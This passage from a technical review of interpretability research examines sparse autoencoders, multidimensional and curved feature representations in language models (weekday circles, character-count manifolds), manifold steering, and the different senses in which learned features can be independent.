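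The first test used synthetic vectors with 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of the true directions. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the vectors but found almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, TopK found 43 per cent and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

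These synthetic features were sparse, one-dimensional and independent, so SAE training can fail to recover the right directions even when the assumptions about features hold exactly.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on two real language models and compared them with partly randomised versions. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, while another let them move during training but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting directions at 0.8 or above. The second version did almost as well as a normal SAE, explaining 79 per cent of the variance compared with 85 per cent and scoring 0.88 for the interpretability of its latents compared with 0.90. It did as well as the normal SAE on a test of causal editing, which aims to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

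The 0.8 limit still allows this version to learn quite a lot. In the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller model, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction, but a direction that moves as far as the limit allows can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The stricter version is a better test of random directions. It explained only 58 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with about 0.73 for a normal SAE. But it matched the normal SAE, at 0.70, when each had to identify a concept from a single latent. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

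The tests are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. At some settings, SAEs scored worse on two of its measures the longer they trained. When Chanin compared four similar designs, with three random starts each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Many reported improvements in SAE design may therefore be noise.

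### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs have often performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. A linear classifier on the raw activation vectors was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier that used one SAE latent couldn't fit its training data. A classifier with about 20 latents fit the data but did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

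Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions, and it too did worse than one trained on the original vectors, so the SAE had discarded useful information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a reason why reconstruction error doesn't reveal this loss. Two reconstructions can have equal error and sparsity but preserve different information that a linear classifier could read from the original. Smith and colleagues were unsure why their SAEs missed harmful intent. The model may not represent it as one basic feature, or the SAEs may have failed to learn a feature that was there.

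The gap can also be large when steering a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of making a language model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one calculated from SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. They also describe an experiment in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights got similar average interpretability scores to SAEs trained on real ones.

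Because of its own results, Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It still released SAEs, some with about a million latents, for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes them as useful to other researchers. Anthropic used SAE features experimentally in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs a valuable tool.

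Most of the remaining enthusiasm for SAEs is for exploration. Smith and colleagues found SAEs helpful for debugging their own data, because the latents revealed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting such as closing brackets. Even there the advantage is uncertain, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in finding such flaws with simpler methods. An SAE that misses many features can still be useful for exploration, but not for a safety check that needs a complete list of them.

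## Features with more than one dimension

A single direction works well for a feature such as "this text is in Korean" but poorly for the days of the week, because it would put the days on a line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. A circle would keep them next to each other, but it takes two directions.

A two-dimensional arrangement doesn't refute the claim that features are single directions, because it could be two one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that distinguishes such a pair from a single two-dimensional feature.

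### When a feature splits

Suppose a feature assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active, so that the inputs form a cloud of points. Shift the cloud, rotate it to any angle, and divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of shift, rotation and division meets either of two conditions. One is that a and b are statistically independent:

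p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

The other is that the cloud is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, one of which lies flat at b = 0:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b),

where w is the share of points in the flat part and δ(b) means that b is exactly zero there. If no choice meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a two-dimensional feature that can be split into two independent features. If a place's latitude gives no information about its longitude, the two numbers are separate features. Latitude and longitude are only roughly independent for real places, since at 45 degrees south there is land at only a few longitudes.

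Their example of a mixture is dog breed. Suppose a layer represents seven breeds as seven points, each equally far from all the others, which takes six dimensions. Six of the points lie in a flat five-dimensional face. The height b above that face is zero for those six breeds and nonzero for the seventh, so the seventh splits off as a separate feature. The same step then works on the remaining six.

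Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are harder to split. If a and b were independent, every value of a would occur with every value of b, so the points would form a rectangular grid. Because seven is prime, the grid would have to be a single row, but the days don't lie on a line. The mixture condition covers few of the days, because a straight line passes through at most two of the seven points. The formula, taken literally, accepts even those two as a flat part, so it is more useful to ask how nearly a feature splits.

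Engels and colleagues use two scores for this. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band around a hyperplane. The mixture index would be 6/7 for the breeds and 2/7 for the days in the idealised examples above.

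To find candidates in real models, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and scored each resulting cloud of points for irreducibility. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The researchers found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

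### Whether the model uses the circle

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that later layers ignore, so Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B uses it to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The model answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then changed the position on the circle, for example from Monday's to Friday's, and set the rest of that activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried points across the plane of the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

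This is good evidence that the model uses the plane to determine the day. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a circle can exist without supporting this kind of arithmetic.

### A curve that stores a count

Some of the most detailed evidence for curved features comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95 per cent of their variance.

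A linear probe, which predicts the count from a single direction, reaches an R² of 0.985 on the same vectors (1 would be perfect). That doesn't show that the model stores the count on a line, because a probe could also do well if the counts lay on a curve like a spiral staircase, where height alone is enough to locate a point.

Bending lets a model use shorter vectors than a single ray requires, and far fewer dimensions than a separate direction for every count. Suppose there are 150 counts, and the vectors for neighbouring counts must be at least δ apart for the model to distinguish them. If every count has its own perpendicular direction, vectors of length 0.7δ are enough, but they take up 150 dimensions. On a single ray, the vectors have lengths from δ to 150δ. On a circle, they all have a length of about 24δ and take up two dimensions. Further bends in a few more dimensions shorten the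 vectors more.

Bending also lets the model compare two counts. An attention head has to detect when the character count is slightly below the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. The head does this by rotating one curve against the other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between matching vectors is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

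The researchers also changed the count in the six-dimensional subspace, and the model then broke the line in a different place. This is stronger evidence than a plot because it identifies a later component that depends on the curve's shape.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that SAE latents in Google's Gemma models divide up the depth of nested brackets neatly, with some latents peaking at particular depths. The latents responded erratically to the size of a number and formed no ordered family for it. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) lists earlier studies that describe numbers as lying on a helix, on circles for their decimal digits, or on a line.

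### Why distance follows similarity

Nearby points on these curves usually stand for similar things, such as consecutive days or close counts. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a theory of this correspondence in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance d between any two. For hue, the distance could be the angle between two colours on the colour wheel. They assume that the layer represents each value z by a unit vector φ(z), which varies continuously with z and is different for each value.

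They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance between the values:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²), where g falls as d grows from zero.

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, and g(0) = 1 because identical values have identical vectors. For a short step this gives

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d².

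So every short step in the representation is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. Any path along the manifold is made up of such steps, so its length is proportional to the length of the matching path between values. For example, if nearby years d apart have cosine similarity 1 − 0.02d², each year adds 0.2 to the length of the curve.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, dates and years. Distances along the curve of dates correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. Measuring each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out, raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

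The theory is only a partial explanation, because it assumes the link between similarity and distance for nearby values and derives it only for long paths. Any smooth curve also fits some scale perfectly, namely the distance along the curve itself. The test is therefore informative only when the researcher chooses the scale in advance, but Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed.

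### Steering along a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* looks for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model. The researchers filled in sentences such as "They are {age} years old" and "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with many values and plotted the activation vectors from layer 19. The vectors for ages and temperatures lay along curves. Those for about 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along the other dimension.

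To steer the model, they then divided each range of values into five to ten bins, averaged the vectors in each bin, and moved the activation from one average to the next in small steps. For temperature they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning", and for age, words from "young" to "elderly". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this kind of steering with the usual method of moving in a straight line. They asked the same Llama model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the average activation vector for each answer, and another curve through the average output probabilities. The table gives the correlation between distances in the activations and distances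 along the output curve.

| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Straight-line activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve moved the probability from one day to the next in order. Steering along a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

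### Seven points or a ring

A curve fitted to the days passes through the space between them whether or not the model uses that space. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the model does use it, since "very early on Monday" moved the representation a little towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in more detail in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the circle is seven separate states.

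Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, near the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the later activations hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smooth behaviour at a late layer shows little about the representation, because little computation remains between that layer and the output.

The time of day lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Adding a clock time rotated the representation by at most 6.3 degrees within the plane, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it by similar amounts. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

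Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps in the ring either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the representation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre, not around the ring. In 32,799 web page excerpts, the points at first looked widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the points formed seven clusters.

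They caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a genuine state, and that some of the pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names. Weekdays are also an easy case for their conclusion because there are only seven. Modell and colleagues' theory predicts this result if the values are just the seven names, because a continuous one-to-one match sends seven separate values to seven separate points. Colours or temperatures would be a harder test, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

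### Adding manifolds together

A sentence may mention a day, a temperature and a colour, so a theory of curved features must also describe how these features combine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses a model called the additive mixture of manifolds, which builds an activation vector in four steps.

1. Give each concept i its own manifold, with intrinsic dimension dᵢ, inside a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions. For a circle, dᵢ = 1 and kᵢ = 2.
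2. Choose a small set S of concepts that are present in the input.
3. For each of them, choose a point mᵢ on its manifold, such as the angle for Friday.
4. Add the corresponding vectors: x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), with the sum taken over S.

For a layer that puts the cup's angle t on a ring and the lamp's brightness s along a perpendicular ray, this gives

x = (cos t, sin t, 0) + s(0, 0, 1) = (cos t, sin t, s),

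and the vectors for all combinations form a cylinder. The photographs themselves don't follow this model, because a brighter lamp enlarges the whole ring.

If a manifold is a ray, its only coordinate is a strength, and it contributes that strength times a fixed direction to the sum. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The model also allows superposition, which occurs when the manifolds' dimensions kᵢ add up to more than the layer's dimension.

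Allowing features to be curved relaxes the low-dimension assumption but not the independence assumption. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), for instance, recovers a concept's manifold from labelled examples by assuming that the concept's value is statistically independent of everything else in the input.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, the same k or fewer latents are active at every point of a k-dimensional manifold, and their strengths act as coordinates. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the manifold, so the active latents change along it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the term "shattering" for the cleanest form of tiling, in which one latent or very few are active at each point. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group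 accounts for the whole shape. All three can reconstruct the vectors accurately.

The paper proves a condition for capture. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose that some k directions span the manifold's subspace, that the reconstruction error is small, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

Then those k directions reconstruct the manifold with an error of the same order. The limit is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the one for character count. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, one pair of near-duplicates violates the condition.

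The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search that can use negative strengths, which most real SAEs can't. If all strengths are positive or zero, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three directions, because two directions reach only the wedge between them. So two latents in an ordinary SAE can't capture such a circle exactly.

The researchers then made synthetic data from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces and helices, placed at random in 128 dimensions. Each vector was the sum of points on four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million vectors, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. With very few active latents, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many, the SAE spread each manifold over redundant ones. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, but still far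 from completely. Four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so four latents can't reconstruct them all exactly.

Five designs of SAE with up to 65,536 latents, trained on Llama's activations, showed dilution. Among the latents that mattered most for representing years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others responded to the decade. The SAE kept explaining more of a manifold's variance long after the number of latents passed the manifold's dimension.

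### Regrouping the scattered latents

If an SAE divides a manifold among many latents, a researcher has to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but the latents that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and those for opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* instead groups latents by when they are active, using the Ising model from the physics of magnets. It records each latent as sᵢ = +1 if active and −1 if not, and fits

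p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly i and j are linked once all the other latents are known. If i and j are active together only because both tend to occur with a third latent, Jᵢⱼ is zero, although the ordinary correlation between i and j is not.

Capture makes the links within a group positive, because its latents are active together. Shattering makes them negative, because when one latent is active, the others are not. Dilution produces links of both signs and is the hardest case to untangle. The method searches for groups with strong links of either sign, then checks that the latents in each group vary in only a few dimensions.

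In the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds best with about 8 to 16 active latents. In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. For colours, days and temperature, where the researchers already knew which latents belonged together, similarity of direction did not separate the groups. The researchers still call the method a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

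Tiling could also explain why SAEs trained on the same data with different random starts learn different latents. Suppose four latents cover a ring, each a quarter-turn from the next. Turning all four by 45 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, but each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest old one. In a comparison of trained SAEs, the dictionaries' directions matched poorly, but the coordinates that the SAEs gave to points on any one manifold matched well. On this account, a search for stable structure should compare how SAEs represent whole manifolds rather than individual latents.

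### Latents spent on common manifolds

A larger SAE may use its extra latents to tile manifolds it has already found instead of finding rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as dividing N latents among features to minimise Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of inputs in which feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when feature i gets nᵢ latents.

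If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent, and an SAE with N latents finds the N most common features. A manifold can keep absorbing latents, because tiling it more finely keeps reducing the loss. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents tiling it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about six times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold limited an SAE with 100 million latents to 3 million features.

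Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, since nobody has measured α or β for a real model. Encouragingly, their SAEs stopped tiling early when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. The weekday feature in GPT-2 varies in both ways. Engels and colleagues describe it as more like a cone than a circle, because its strength sets the radius.

### The defence of directions

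Every curve described so far lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, so a sum of directions can still represent it exactly. Two directions, with strengths cos t and sin t, are enough for the weekday plane. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. But the two strengths cannot vary independently, because cos² t + sin² t = 1. Someone who studied each direction alone would miss this constraint and might test combinations that the model never produces.

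Tiling is a second defence, and a good one for many purposes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents, usually two or three active at a time, closely reproduce the curve of 150 character counts. Researchers found the curve by noticing those latents in the dictionary. However, tiling splits one variable into ten latents, and the researchers describe the extra pieces and interactions as a kind of complexity tax.

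Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that representations have one correct set of basic features. They prove that if a dictionary describes every input exactly with at most K features at a time, any smaller exact dictionary must use at least 2K features on some inputs. Under similar conditions, larger SAEs should keep the common features that smaller ones find. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs of about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is strong evidence against the view that dictionaries are mostly arbitrary.

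However, the theorem requires every set of K features to be active sometimes with no others, and manifolds violate this condition. The two axes of the weekday plane nearly always occur together, while the tiles for Monday and Thursday hardly ever do. The 70 per cent could therefore be features that are single directions, and some of the other 30 per cent could be pieces of manifolds. Peng and colleagues' results don't establish whether this is the case.

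"Manifold" may be too strong a word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes its use of the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope". Seven separate points are a manifold only in the trivial, zero-dimensional sense, and fitting a smooth curve through them adds nothing unless the model uses the points in between.

### What would decide it

The two views make different predictions about the space between known values. If a concept has a continuous manifold, ordinary text should sometimes produce the intermediate points, and steering the model to them at an early layer should produce intermediate behaviour. If it is a set of separate directions, the gaps should be empty and the behaviour should change in steps. Gupta and colleagues ran both tests on the weekdays, and both results favoured separate states. Nobody has reported the same pair of tests on temperature or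 colour, which do have intermediate values.

Researchers can also use steering to compare possible shapes for a representation. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* points out that successful steering along a fitted curve shows that the model uses the representation, but does not test the curve against other shapes. For numbers, a researcher could steer along a line, a helix and a set of digit circles, and see which best predicts the model's answers.

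Both views could be right about different features. The weekdays seem to be separate states that share a plane, while the character count behaves like a curve that attention heads rotate as a whole. A researcher who breaks a layer into single directions would need to run these tests on each feature to know which kind it is.

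## What it means for features to be independent

Assuming that features are independent lets a researcher study each one alone, whether it is a direction or a curve. Researchers use "independent" in four senses, and features can be independent in one sense but not another.

### Four definitions

Statistical independence concerns which features occur together. Features a and b are independent when p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), and Engels and colleagues use this condition to decide whether a feature splits in two.

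If a "handle" feature is active for 10 per cent of photographs and a "bright" feature for 20 per cent, they are independent only if they are active together for 2 per cent.

Linear independence is about directions. A set of directions is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with n dimensions has room for at most n such directions, so the features of a layer in superposition can't all be linearly independent. Researchers usually ask only that the directions be nearly perpendicular,

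|dᵢ · dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different features,

where ε is a small number. Neither condition depends on how often the features occur.

Independent additivity is about explanations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, define it for a list z of feature strengths. Let zᵢ be the same list with every feature except i set to zero, and let e be an explanation, either in words or as a vector. The features are independently additive if

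e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Adding explanations in words means putting the descriptions side by side, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" give "the big blue bouncy ball". Ayonrinde and colleagues argue, much as Bricken and colleagues do, that people can't understand a network unless its explanations add in this way. Otherwise they would also have to learn how pairs of latents combine, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs.

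Non-interaction is about what the network computes from the features. Let F(a) be the response of some later part of the network when only feature a is active, F(a, b) its response to both features, and F(0) its response to neither. The features don't interact if

F(a, b) − F(0) = (F(a) − F(0)) + (F(b) − F(0)).

A linear layer always satisfies this equation, but a ReLU layer often doesn't.

### Independent in one sense only

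Suppose features a and b are each 0 or 1, and a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. If a separate fair coin toss sets each feature and their directions are perpendicular, the features are independent both statistically and geometrically. They still interact, because neither affects the neuron's output unless the other is on. Someone who tested each feature with the other off would conclude that neither matters.

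Now suppose that each feature is on for half of the inputs, but never at the same time as the other. Each feature then determines the other, so they are as dependent as two features can be. Yet the neuron's output is 0 for every input, so adding up the separate effects gives the right answer on all the data. The weights still contain the interaction, which appears when someone artificially activates both features.

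Perpendicular directions can also carry perfectly correlated features. If a has direction (1, 0), b has direction (0, 1), and they are always on together, every activation vector is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). We cannot learn from such data, however much we collect, what either feature does alone. Conversely, the five features of the two-dimensional pentagon are statistically independent, but their directions overlap, so they interact once a ReLU is applied to the projections. For example, the output for feature 1 is 1 when only feature 1 is active, 0 when only feature 3 is active, and 0.191 when both are.

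Additivity depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. An SAE's decoder adds up one vector per latent, so its latents are always independently additive as an explanation of the activation vector. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that additivity would also let a researcher predict the effect of changing one feature without knowing the others, but this also requires non-interaction, which a linear decoder doesn't guarantee. In the neuron example, "a is present and b is present" fully describes the activation vector, but the separate effects of a and b don't add up to the neuron's output.

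### Counting bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues use additivity to compare dictionaries by description length, the number of bits it takes to send somebody the explanation of an activation vector. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the average cost is the sum of the latents' entropies. For a latent that is simply on with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

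A rough upper limit on the description length is L(B + log₂ D) bits, where L of the D latents are active and each strength takes B bits. For one SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per strength, this gives about 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens has only one latent active at a time, but identifying it takes so many bits that the formula gives about 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The SAE has the shortest description, but it loses 7 per cent of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

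The sum of the entropies is the shortest possible description only if the latents are statistically independent. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and a quarter mention a bird. Sending "animal" and "bird" separately takes 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 bits. Since every bird is an animal, we can instead send "animal" first and "bird" only if the answer is yes, which takes 1.5 bits. A penalty on active latents favours using one latent for birds and another for all other animals. These two are never active together, so the average number of active latents falls from 0.75 to 0.5, but the description takes 1.62 bits.

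Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore propose SAEs whose latents form trees, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is. A person can then study each tree as a unit, so only the trees have to be independent of each other.

### Independent coordinates fill the space

The independence assumption and the low-dimension assumption pull against each other. Vandermeulen and colleagues point out that the manifold hypothesis can't hold if the coordinates of the data are independent. Suppose a point has n independent coordinates, each with a probability density. Their joint density is the product

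p(x) = p₁(x₁) p₂(x₂) … pₙ(xₙ),

and the probability of any region is the integral of this density over the region's volume. A surface with fewer than n dimensions has no volume, so the probability that a point lies on it is zero. For example, two independent coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and no curve contains any share of the points.

Data on a low-dimensional surface must therefore have dependent coordinates, as neighbouring pixels do. Vandermeulen and colleagues build a different theory on the weaker dependence between distant pixels. In small photographs from CIFAR-10, they found that two pixels one row and four columns apart seemed almost completely independent among images that had the same value at a pixel next to the first one. Their model assumes that distant regions of an image are independent given the values of a wide enough band of pixels between them.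 Under this model, the data can have full dimension, and they offer it as an addition to the manifold hypothesis.

The argument about volume doesn't apply to on/off features, which have no density, and it is weak for sparse features, which are exactly zero most of the time. If 400 independent features are each active for 1 per cent of inputs, about 99.7 per cent of inputs have ten or fewer active features, so nearly all the data lie on a collection of flat pieces with at most ten dimensions each. The synthetic data in *Toy Models of Superposition* can therefore have independent features and still leave most of the space empty.

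### Independent causes behind dependent measurements

Both assumptions can also hold if independence applies to a few hidden factors s and low dimension applies to the data x = g(s), whose many coordinates can be dependent. For the photographs of the cup, the factors are the angle and the brightness, which are independent if the photographer sets the turntable and the lamp without regard to each other.

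Recovering the factors from the photographs alone is difficult. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to do this by looking for a transformation of the data whose outputs are statistically independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that this works if g is linear and the factors aren't normally distributed, but that a nonlinear g requires further assumptions. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that without those assumptions, infinitely many solutions have independent outputs.

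Two factors are enough to show why.

1. Convert each factor to a number that follows the standard bell curve by matching percentiles, so that the median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes about 1. Call the results u and v.
2. Rotate the plane by 45 degrees, which gives (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. The joint density of u and v depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation doesn't change it, and the two new numbers are also independent.
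3. Convert the new numbers back to the original distributions by reversing the first step.

The new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones and are just as independent. With a suitably altered g they produce the same photographs, but each mixes angle and brightness, so changing one would both move the cup and change the lamp. No method that relies on independence alone could choose the right pair.

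Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem of this kind for two or more factors. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones. In experiments, Locatello and colleagues also could not identify which models had well-separated factors without some supervision.

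The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out success on real data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) observes that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. One remedy is to use an extra variable, such as a class label or time, that changes the distribution of the factors enough to tell them apart. Other remedies restrict g. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions about g alone can be enough. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) assumes that each factor influences g independently of the others.

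SAEs also restrict g, the map from features to activation vectors, by assuming that it is linear and that few features are active at once. Independence can't single out the right features, so if SAEs find them, it is because those two assumptions are nearly true.

### Correlated features in small models

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model of superposition on correlated features as well as independent ones. In some sets, the features were either all active or all inactive, and in others, only one could be active at a time. With enough room, the model gave correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room, it put them side by side, and with less still, it stored only their shared direction, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

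When a model represented three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, very sparse features formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged into one direction. In a larger model, the features within each correlated set were nearly perpendicular. If real networks do the same, superposition might cause little interference among the features that are active on any one topic.

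Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial correlations with real ones. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages of WikiText and trained the same kind of model to compress these lists. The model gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so "December" in a passage helped it reconstruct "Christmas".

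Interference can help. For example, suppose two features are always active together at strength 1, and both are represented by the same vector of length 0.707. Each feature's output is 0.5 from its own strength plus 0.5 from the other's, which gives the correct value of 1. Sharing directions also takes smaller weights than giving each feature its own, and Prieto and colleagues found more sharing in models whose training penalised large weights.

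The twelve months formed a circle in their model, as they do in GPT-2. They also formed a circle in the raw word counts, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A circle can therefore come from correlations in the text alone, without any arithmetic on dates. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs because the concepts are related. It argues that treating related features as independent directions loses information.

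### Absorption and hedging

A feature that is a special case of another can't occur without the more general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested how SAEs handle this kind of dependence. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active for 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others for 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

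They then let the second feature occur only together with the first, at the same overall frequency as before. The first latent stopped activating whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions. The reconstruction was still perfect, but when both features were present, only one latent was active instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

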